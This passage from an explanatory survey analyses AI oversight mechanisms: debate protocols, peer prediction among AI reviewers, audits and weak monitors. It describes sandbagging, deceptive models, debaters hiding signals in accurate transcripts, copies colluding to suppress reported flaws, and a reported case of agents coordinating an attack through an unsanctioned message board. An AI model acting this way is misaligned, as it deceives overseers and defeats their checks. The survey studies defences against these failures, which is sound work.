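The checker chooses the weights with the smallest total and rejects the argument if that total exceeds ρ. Otherwise it picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If the conclusion is false, reversing all the false subclaims would change it, so their weights add up to at least 1, while the weights of all the subclaims add up to at most ρ. The checker therefore picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d levels, it exposes a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

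One run may not expose a wrong answer. With ρ = 4 and three levels, it does so with probability 1/64, so the designer needs about 290 runs to raise the probability to 99%. Each run takes one human judgment, whereas checking everything would take almost a million if each claim had 99 subclaims.

Li and colleagues prove that this works for every question, not just on average, and describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters. A prover that knows the right answer and a stable argument for it wins for certain, whatever the checker does. The term is slightly too strong for the checker. A checker that knew which subclaim was false would do better to pick it than to choose at random, although the advantage would be tiny after many runs.

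Checking the argument requires following its structure but not understanding its subject, so it seems ordinary software could do it. A prover that preferred the false outcome might still risk lying, but it could no longer rely on a second debater with the same preference to leave the lie unchallenged.

Li and colleagues also show that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box that only answers questions. Any such protocol needs on the order of ρᵈ human judgments, even if the checker is honest and sees the whole argument.

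### Judges who make mistakes

Both protocols assume that the human answers the final, simple question correctly. Small errors matter a lot when the designer uses many spot checks. If the human wrongly rejects 1% of true subclaims at random, and the designer rejects an answer after a single lost run, an honest prover has only about a 5% chance of surviving 290 runs. The designer could allow a few losses, but with ρ = 4 and three levels, a dishonest prover may lose only 1.6% of its runs because of its lies.

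The debaters also have to learn what convinces the judge. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, criticise earlier theory for assuming that debaters know this from the start. In their model, debaters face a series of questions and see only the judge's verdict after each debate, never the right answer. Lechner and colleagues construct cases where adversarial debaters can't learn to answer correctly, but cooperating debaters make only a limited number of mistakes. The cooperating debaters choose their arguments to learn as much as possible from each verdict.

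Wrong verdicts cause more mistakes in this model than in ordinary online learning. For any m above 1, there are cases in which the best learner makes m mistakes with a perfect judge but at least on the order of m times k mistakes if the judge errs k times. In ordinary online learning, the number of mistakes grows roughly in line with k, so the learner's error rate approaches the rate of false feedback, which may never happen with debate.

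### Experiments

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) tests whether a real judge favours the truth by measuring how much more a language model scores when it argues for the true answer than when it argues for the false one. Let p be the probability that the judge gives to the true answer when the model argues for it, and p′ the probability that the judge gives to the false answer when the model argues for that. Under the paper's scoring rule, the difference in score is 2(p − p′), which is 2 if the truth always convinces the judge and falsehood never does, and 0 if the two are equally convincing.

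The experiment used 100 school mathematics problems, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. The judge was a weak model, GPT-4o mini, and the debaters were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. Some debaters had a calculator, but the judge did not.

| Method | Advantage of truth |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| The judge decides alone | 1.24 |
| The judge reads one argument for one side | 1.23 |
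| The judge questions one adviser (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

These figures mean that the judge gave the right answer a probability of about 85% on average when both debaters spoke at the same time, compared with 81% without any help, so debate added about four percentage points. Debate did much better than a single adviser, a common baseline in such experiments, mostly because an adviser could easily mislead the judge. More persuasive debaters increased the advantage of truth, but extra turns made no significant difference, perhaps because the problems were simple.

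This experiment estimates the reward for telling the truth against a lying opponent, which was 0.6 in the example above. It can't show whether two debaters would both choose the false answer, because Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues assigned them opposite sides. They also told the models what to argue instead of training them to win, and the models date from 2024.

More recent work studies debate as a source of training rewards. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) finds that debate works better than a single adviser or judging the answer alone. It also cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best for a given gap in strength between the supervisor and the supervised system. In all four games, however, supervision succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

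*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tracked debaters during reinforcement learning with an AI judge. A model trained this way may learn to please the judge without giving better answers, a problem called reward hacking. Debate kept the judge reliable during training, raised the answering model's peak accuracy, and prevented accuracy from falling afterward. The paper contrasts this with earlier work in which accuracy rose but reward hacking got worse, and notes that the model in that work had almost mastered its problems before training.

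The results also depend on who judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* used an AI judge, but *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate helped human judges and not weaker models. Each person in that experiment judged only one debate, so that earlier debates couldn't influence the verdict. Human judges also have weaknesses, according to *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026). Its debate speeches follow a fixed list of facts and a separate style plan, so the presentation can vary while the evidence stays the same.

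### Honest debaters with other aims

Even a debate that always ends in the right verdict can do harm. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can usually win with many different sets of accurate claims. It can choose among these sets, and frame and order the claims, to serve some other purpose, such as influencing what the judge believes about a different question.

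They demonstrate this with a version of the 2023 protocol in which a debater reports the probability of each next step in a long computation. Its opponent can challenge a report, but the judge rejects the report only if it is wrong by more than a certain margin. Within that margin, the debater can shade its reports up or down to signal a fact unrelated to the question. Each report reveals very little, but the total information revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, and the small distortions don't affect the debater's chance of winning.

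Full implementation doesn't protect against hidden signals in the transcript, because the outcome in these models is only the verdict. If what the debaters write can influence people or other systems, a designer also has to treat the transcript as part of the outcome. Holland and colleagues propose that the opponent also look for small deviations that persist over several rounds. This leaves less room for hidden signals but gives the judge more work, and it doesn't guarantee that the transcript reveals nothing else.

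## Several AI reporters scored against one another

A debate needs a judge who favours the truth at least slightly. A designer without such a judge might ask several AI systems the same question and reward each according to how its report fits the others'. Economists call this method peer prediction. Bergemann and colleagues include it in a general theory of mechanisms for AI systems whose preferences and abilities the designer doesn't know.

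### Abilities that a system can hide but not fake

In the model, a system's type covers the actions it can carry out, its preferences, its beliefs and the quality of the information it will receive. After reporting a type, the system learns more and then acts. It might pretend to be weak and then do something dangerous, so the designer needs it to obey as well as report honestly. The designer controls the system through rewards that can depend on the reports, the actions and the state, and can forbid an action by setting its reward to minus infinity.

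A weak AI system can't fake ability by passing a test that is beyond it, so passing is a kind of hard evidence. A capable system can still hide its ability by failing on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging.

How much this helps depends on how ability and preferences are related. Suppose the designer tests a system and then decides which actions to permit. If more capable systems are less biased, she does as well as if she knew both ability and bias. She can give capable systems more freedom, so they have no reason to hide their ability, and weak systems can't imitate them. If more capable systems are more biased, she would like to restrict them, but they would then fail the test on purpose. Bergemann and colleagues show that in this case she can do no better than give every system the same permissions.

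The peer prediction result needs two assumptions. Any two types of a system must have different beliefs about the other systems' types, and the designer must be able to raise rewards without limit and at no loss to herself. Any rule the systems are able to carry out can then be an equilibrium. The designer rewards each system with the quadratic score for predicting the other reports, multiplied by a number Λ large enough to outweigh any gain from lying. She subtracts from this reward the utility that the reported type would get from the prescribed actions, and forbids all other actions.

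The proof allows for every lie, including a system claiming abilities it lacks. But the subtracted utility may depend on the true state, and then the designer has to observe that state to calculate the reward.

### Two reviewers

Bergemann and colleagues illustrate the result with two systems, each of type H or L. The state is 1 or 0 with equal probability. In state 1 both systems have type H. In state 0 one of them, chosen at random, has type L and the other has type H.

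For example, two AI systems might review a computer program. If the program is safe, neither finds a flaw, and if it has a flaw, exactly one finds it. A system is type L if it has found a flaw and type H if it has not. Both systems want the program approved, but the designer wants to approve it only if it is safe, so she should approve it when both report H. She gets 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one.

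A reviewer of type H thinks that the other has type H with probability 2/3, while a reviewer of type L is certain of it. The quadratic scores, before multiplication by Λ, are:

| Reviewer's own report | The other reports H | The other reports L |
|---|---|---|
| H (no flaw) | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| L (flaw) | 1 | −1 |

Suppose the other reviewer is honest. Type H gets 2/3 · 7/9 + 1/3 · 1/9 = 5/9 on average from telling the truth and 2/3 · 1 − 1/3 · 1 = 1/3 from lying. Type L gets 1 from telling the truth and 7/9 from lying. The rest of the reward cancels each system's preference for approval, so honesty is an equilibrium in which every decision is right.

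Bergemann and colleagues leave full implementation to future work and don't work out the other equilibria of this example, but we can find them from the table. A reviewer does better by reporting H if it expects the other reviewer to report H with a probability below 5/6, and by reporting L if that probability is higher.

Now suppose reviewer 1 always says H and reviewer 2 always says L, whatever they have seen. Reviewer 1 gets 1/9 and would get −1 by switching. Reviewer 2 gets 1 and would get 7/9 by switching. Both would do worse by switching, so this is a strict equilibrium. The designer rejects every program, and her expected payoff falls from 1 to 1/2.

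In another equilibrium, both reviewers ignore the program and say H at random with probability 5/6. Each then averages 2/3, the same as when both are honest. The designer again gets 1/2. If reading the program takes any effort, the reviewers are better off not reading it.

The example also has an equilibrium in which both systems disobey, because both get minus infinity if either one does. If one disobeys, the other can't improve its payoff by obeying. The designer can fix this by making each system's penalty depend only on its own action.

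The false reports are harder to remove. Reviewer 1 could bet that reviewer 2 will report a flaw, but the general mechanism that uses such bets also needs an integer game. Whitmeyer's payments don't apply because they require independent types.

### Proof of a flaw, and audits

One remedy is to require any reviewer that reports a flaw to point it out. If the designer can check the flaw, type H can no longer claim to be type L, so it always reports H. This rules out the false equilibrium, which needed one reviewer to invent flaws while the other hid them. Type L is now certain that the other reviewer will report H, and gets 1 by showing the flaw but only 7/9 by hiding it. Honesty is then the only equilibrium, even if reviewers may randomise.

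If a reviewer can't prove what it has found, the designer may still be able to learn the truth in some cases, perhaps by paying experts for a full examination. She can then score each report against the state instead of the other report. Type H thinks the program is safe with probability 2/3, and type L knows that it isn't. The scores are:

| Reviewer's own report | The program is safe | The program has a flaw |
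|---|---|---|
| H (no flaw) | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| L (flaw) | −1 | 1 |

Type H now expects 5/9 from telling the truth and −1/3 from lying. Type L expects 1 from telling the truth and 1/9 from lying. Lying lowers either type's expected reward by 8/9 per audit, compared with 2/9 under peer scoring, and this loss doesn't depend on what the other reviewer does. If the designer rewards only audited reports and the rewards fully offset the wish for approval, honesty is the only equilibrium, no matter how rare the audits are.

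If the cancellation isn't perfect, the incentive from the audits has to exceed any remaining incentive to lie. With audits in 1% of cases and a possible gain of 1 from lying, she must multiply the scores by more than 112.

Adding peer scores in the cases that the designer doesn't audit can bring the false equilibrium back. When reviewer 1 always says H, reviewer 2 can gain 2/9 by inventing a flaw in an unaudited case, and loses 8/9 by doing so in an audited one. If both scores have the same scale, reviewer 2 keeps inventing flaws unless the designer audits more than one case in five.

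Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove a general version of this for people who grade each other's work. A grader can read an essay carefully, or just check its length and count the grammatical mistakes. If all graders use the same superficial feature, their grades will agree. A mechanism based only on the grades, and designed without knowing how the graders' information is distributed, can't detect which feature they are using, so it can't guarantee that careful grading earns the highest reward.

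Gao and colleagues then let the designer obtain some grades from trusted people. If she rewards graders only for agreeing with the trusted grades, and pays a fixed amount for work she doesn't check, honest and careful grading can be a dominant strategy. Gao and colleagues consider all the peer-prediction mechanisms they know of that work without knowledge of the distribution, and show that adding peer scores never reduces the number of checks the designer needs, even if she only wants honesty to be the equilibrium that graders like best. A peer score gives graders a reason to follow the group, so the checks have to outweigh that reason as well as the effort of grading carefully.

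The two reviewers also need an incentive to read the program. A reviewer that never reads it does best by always saying H, which earns an average of 4/9 per audit, while one that reads it and reports honestly averages 2/3. The extra 2/9 per audit outweighs the effort of reading only if audits are frequent enough or the rewards are large enough.

Audits can also separate the types in this example, even though type diversity fails. Both types want approval equally, so no menu of fixed decisions can separate them. But a reward of 1 given only if the program turns out to be safe is worth 2/3 to type H and nothing to type L. The audited scores act as a menu of such rewards, and each type prefers the one meant for it. Unlike the menus used for virtual implementation, they don't require the designer to sometimes decide at random.

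Like peer scores, however, audits can't distinguish two systems that judge the program the same way but would act differently if someone ran it.

### Opposed biases and a weak monitor

Two other examples in Bergemann and colleagues' paper do have a unique equilibrium. In one, two systems know a number θ, and the designer wants each to choose an action equal to θ, but system i prefers θ + bᵢ. The designer doesn't know the biases b₁ and b₂, but she knows a curve on which one falls as the other rises. She infers both biases from the difference between the two actions, and chooses rewards that cancel the biases.

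If the biases are equal and opposite, the reward simplifies to a penalty on disagreement, equal to (1/η − 1)/2 times the squared difference between the actions, where η is a small number she chooses. With biases of 0.3 and −0.3 and η = 0.1, the systems choose θ + 0.03 and θ − 0.03. A smaller η brings their actions closer to θ. But two systems that both have a bias of 0.3 would choose θ + 0.3 under the same penalty, because their actions match and the penalty is zero.

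In the other example, a strong system acts and a weak one monitors it. The strong system learns θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and its ideal action is θ + b. The monitor doesn't know θ, but it observes b, perhaps by reading the strong system's reasoning. The monitor has its own bias, w, so its ideal action is θ + w.

If the monitor can choose the strong system's rewards freely, the action is θ + w and the designer loses w². The designer could instead let the monitor choose only between approving the strong system's action and imposing the fixed action 1/2. Suppose w = 0.1, so that the designer loses 0.01 when the monitor chooses rewards freely. Under the restricted choice, if b = 0.3, the monitor approves and the designer loses 0.09, which is worse for her. If b = 0, she loses nothing when the monitor approves, so giving a biased monitor more control can make the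 result worse.

The designer can do better by restricting which rewards the monitor may choose. The monitor reports a number b̂, which sets a reward of −2b̂ · a for each action a between 0 and 1. If b̂ = b, the reward cancels the strong system's bias. The designer also allows one action far above 1 and one far below 0, with rewards that make them attractive only after a false report.

Suppose the extreme actions are 1.8 and −0.8, and a monitor with w = 0.1 understates b by 0.1. The strong system chooses θ + 0.1, the monitor's preferred action, when θ is below 0.9, and chooses 1.8 when θ is above 0.9. The monitor's average loss is about 0.056, compared with 0.01 if it reports b correctly.

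Bergemann and colleagues prove that the correct report is the monitor's only optimal choice, and that the strong system then chooses θ with probability one. The designer needs to know only an upper limit on the size of the monitor's bias, but the monitor must see b accurately. The designer must also be willing to let the strong system take the extreme actions after a false report, which would be hard to accept if those actions were dangerous.

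### Peer prediction with language models

The mechanism for the two reviewers requires the designer to know what each type believes. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a language model to estimate these probabilities instead. This model, called the expert, calculates how likely one system's answer is, first without and then with another system's answer in front of it. The system whose answer the expert has read, called the source, earns

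log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer),

where the target is the system whose answer the expert predicts. Each system takes both roles in turn. The idea is that someone who can solve a hard problem can often also guess where others will go wrong.

In their training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B (8 billion parameters) on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They also had four copies of the original model answer questions, with one copy instructed to deceive. They ranked the answers by peer score and trained the less accurate model on 120,000 pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer. The expert had only 135 million parameters.

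This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the ratings of a judge model with 7 billion parameters. The full set had 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, and Qiu and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure the results.

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could identify deceptive answers from models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Judge models did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer scores still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times the size of the expert. The researchers suggest that misleading answers harm weak experts more because weak experts have to rely on the source, while strong ones can work out most of the answer by themselves.

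A larger expert was sometimes worse than useless. This is how strongly the scores correlated with whether individual answers were correct, for models with up to 8 billion parameters:

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer score | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues note that such correlations tend to be low because an answer is either right or wrong. They find a correlation of 0.50 between average scores and average accuracy across subjects. The correlation was about 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. When an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model answered the same questions, the honest copy scored higher on between 44% and 81% of them, depending on the models. A designer would therefore have to test an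 expert on questions with known answers before trusting it elsewhere, as Qiu and colleagues recommend.

The theory shows that honesty is an equilibrium if all the systems and experts start from the same probabilities. If they don't, honesty is an approximate equilibrium when there are enough systems and experts. Suppose that learning one answer changes the log-probability of another by at most 1, that the systems' own log-probabilities differ by at most 1, and that there are four possible answers. The theorem then requires about 1,500 systems and as many experts to guarantee with 95% confidence that no system can gain more than 0.1 by lying. The training experiment used four systems and one expert, so this guarantee explains little of its success.

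The theorems cover lies by one system at a time, and Qiu and colleagues name collusion as an open problem. They tested groups of four systems in which one, two or three were deceptive. With an expert of 7 billion parameters, the deceptive answers scored higher than the honest ones when at least half the systems were deceptive. An expert with 0.36 billion parameters did better, although the results were mixed when three of the four systems were deceptive.

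AI systems can score higher by colluding than by answering honestly. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, and each system independently finds the right one 80% of the time. Two honest systems then agree 68% of the time. If the expert knows this, a system scores log₂(0.68/0.5) = 0.44 bits when the answers agree and −0.64 when they differ, so an honest system averages about 0.10. But if every system always gives the first answer, each scores 0.44 every time, and one that deviates scores −0.64.

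In Qiu and colleagues' theory, the experts are also players, rewarded for accurate predictions. An expert would come to expect the constant answer, which would then earn the systems nothing. The experts in the experiments didn't learn, but even experts that do learn can't prevent the kind of collusion that Gao and colleagues describe. If both systems base their answers on an irrelevant feature of the question that is equally likely to indicate either answer, each system's answer predicts the other's perfectly and earns a full bit.

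The models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and most of the deceptive ones lied because of their instructions. Ordinary training with human feedback had led one to mislead people, and its results were similar. But none of the deceptive models chose its lies to raise its peer score. The experiments therefore show that honest answers often score well among mostly honest answers, but not what answers systems would learn to give if a designer trained them all together on these scores.

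### Rewards that act through training

Bergemann and colleagues offer several readings of "preferences" for AI systems. The word may refer to whatever training has reinforced, or it may only be a compact way to describe consistent choices. They also give two reasons why a system might respond to incentives. The system may understand how its answers affect its later treatment, or training may keep the behaviour that earned high rewards without the system understanding this.

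In either case, the assumption of unlimited rewards is doubtful. Qiu and colleagues' training method uses only which of two answers scored higher. Multiplying all the scores by Λ doesn't change that, so it can't strengthen the incentive.

A training method that only counts which answer scored higher can favour a lie even when the truth has the higher average score. Suppose reviewer 2 is honest and reviewer 1 has type H. Two times out of three, reviewer 2 says H, and reviewer 1 would score 1 for falsely reporting a flaw and 7/9 for telling the truth. The truth has the higher average only because the lie scores so badly in the remaining third of cases. The logarithmic score has the same defect in this example, but the audited score doesn't, because under it the truth scores higher two times out of three for type H and always for type L.

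The usual guarantees of honesty assume that a reporter's utility rises in proportion to its score. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025) instead require that, for every possible score, honesty give at least as good a chance of exceeding it as any other strategy. No earlier mechanism meets this requirement without strong assumptions, but they construct one that does for reports with two possible values.

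### Copies of the same model

Peer scoring works only if a system's information helps it predict the other reports. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on AI-assisted research in economic theory, describes a proposed scheme to reward honest grading that lacked this property. Its score didn't depend on the grader's own information, so always giving the same grade would have scored at least as well as grading honestly. The method's internal reviewer rejected the scheme.

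AI systems can have private information. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, point out that each system reads only a limited amount of text, has parameters that are hard to interpret, and may reveal its reasoning selectively. But two copies of one model that read the same text have almost the same information. If they make the same mistake, their honest answers agree, and the peer score rewards both.

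Copies may also change together, because training can update the parameters they share. In an equilibrium, no reporter can gain by deviating alone, but copies that deviate together might. If both reviewers always say H, each scores 7/9, more than the 2/3 they average by being honest. This isn't an equilibrium, because either could get 1 by reporting a flaw instead. But the other's score would then drop to 1/9, and the total would fall from 14/9 to 10/9. Training that maximises the copies' *total* score would therefore teach them never to report a flaw, and the designer would approve every program.

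### What the designer has to know

The scores for the two reviewers are based on the assumption that half of all programs are safe. If more than 71% are safe, a reviewer that has found no flaw does better by inventing one, even if the other reviewer is honest, because it is so confident that the other will say H. With the audited scores, honesty remains best as long as more than 20% of programs are safe. The designer could use audits to estimate the share of safe programs and adjust the scores, but a system that expected this might change its reports to influence the later scores. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the static theory to such cases, where a system's behaviour affects its later rewards and permissions.

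The two-reviewer model also assumes that the systems can't tell each other what they have found, which may be hard to enforce. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, describes how OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on the company Hugging Face through an unsanctioned message board. According to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*, the agents were meant to work in isolation.

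Under peer scoring, reviewers that can talk to each other may agree to always report H and share the higher total score. They would gain nothing from this agreement if the designer based their rewards only on audits. A reviewer that heard about a flaw from the other would then have an incentive to report it too, and the designer would still reject the program.
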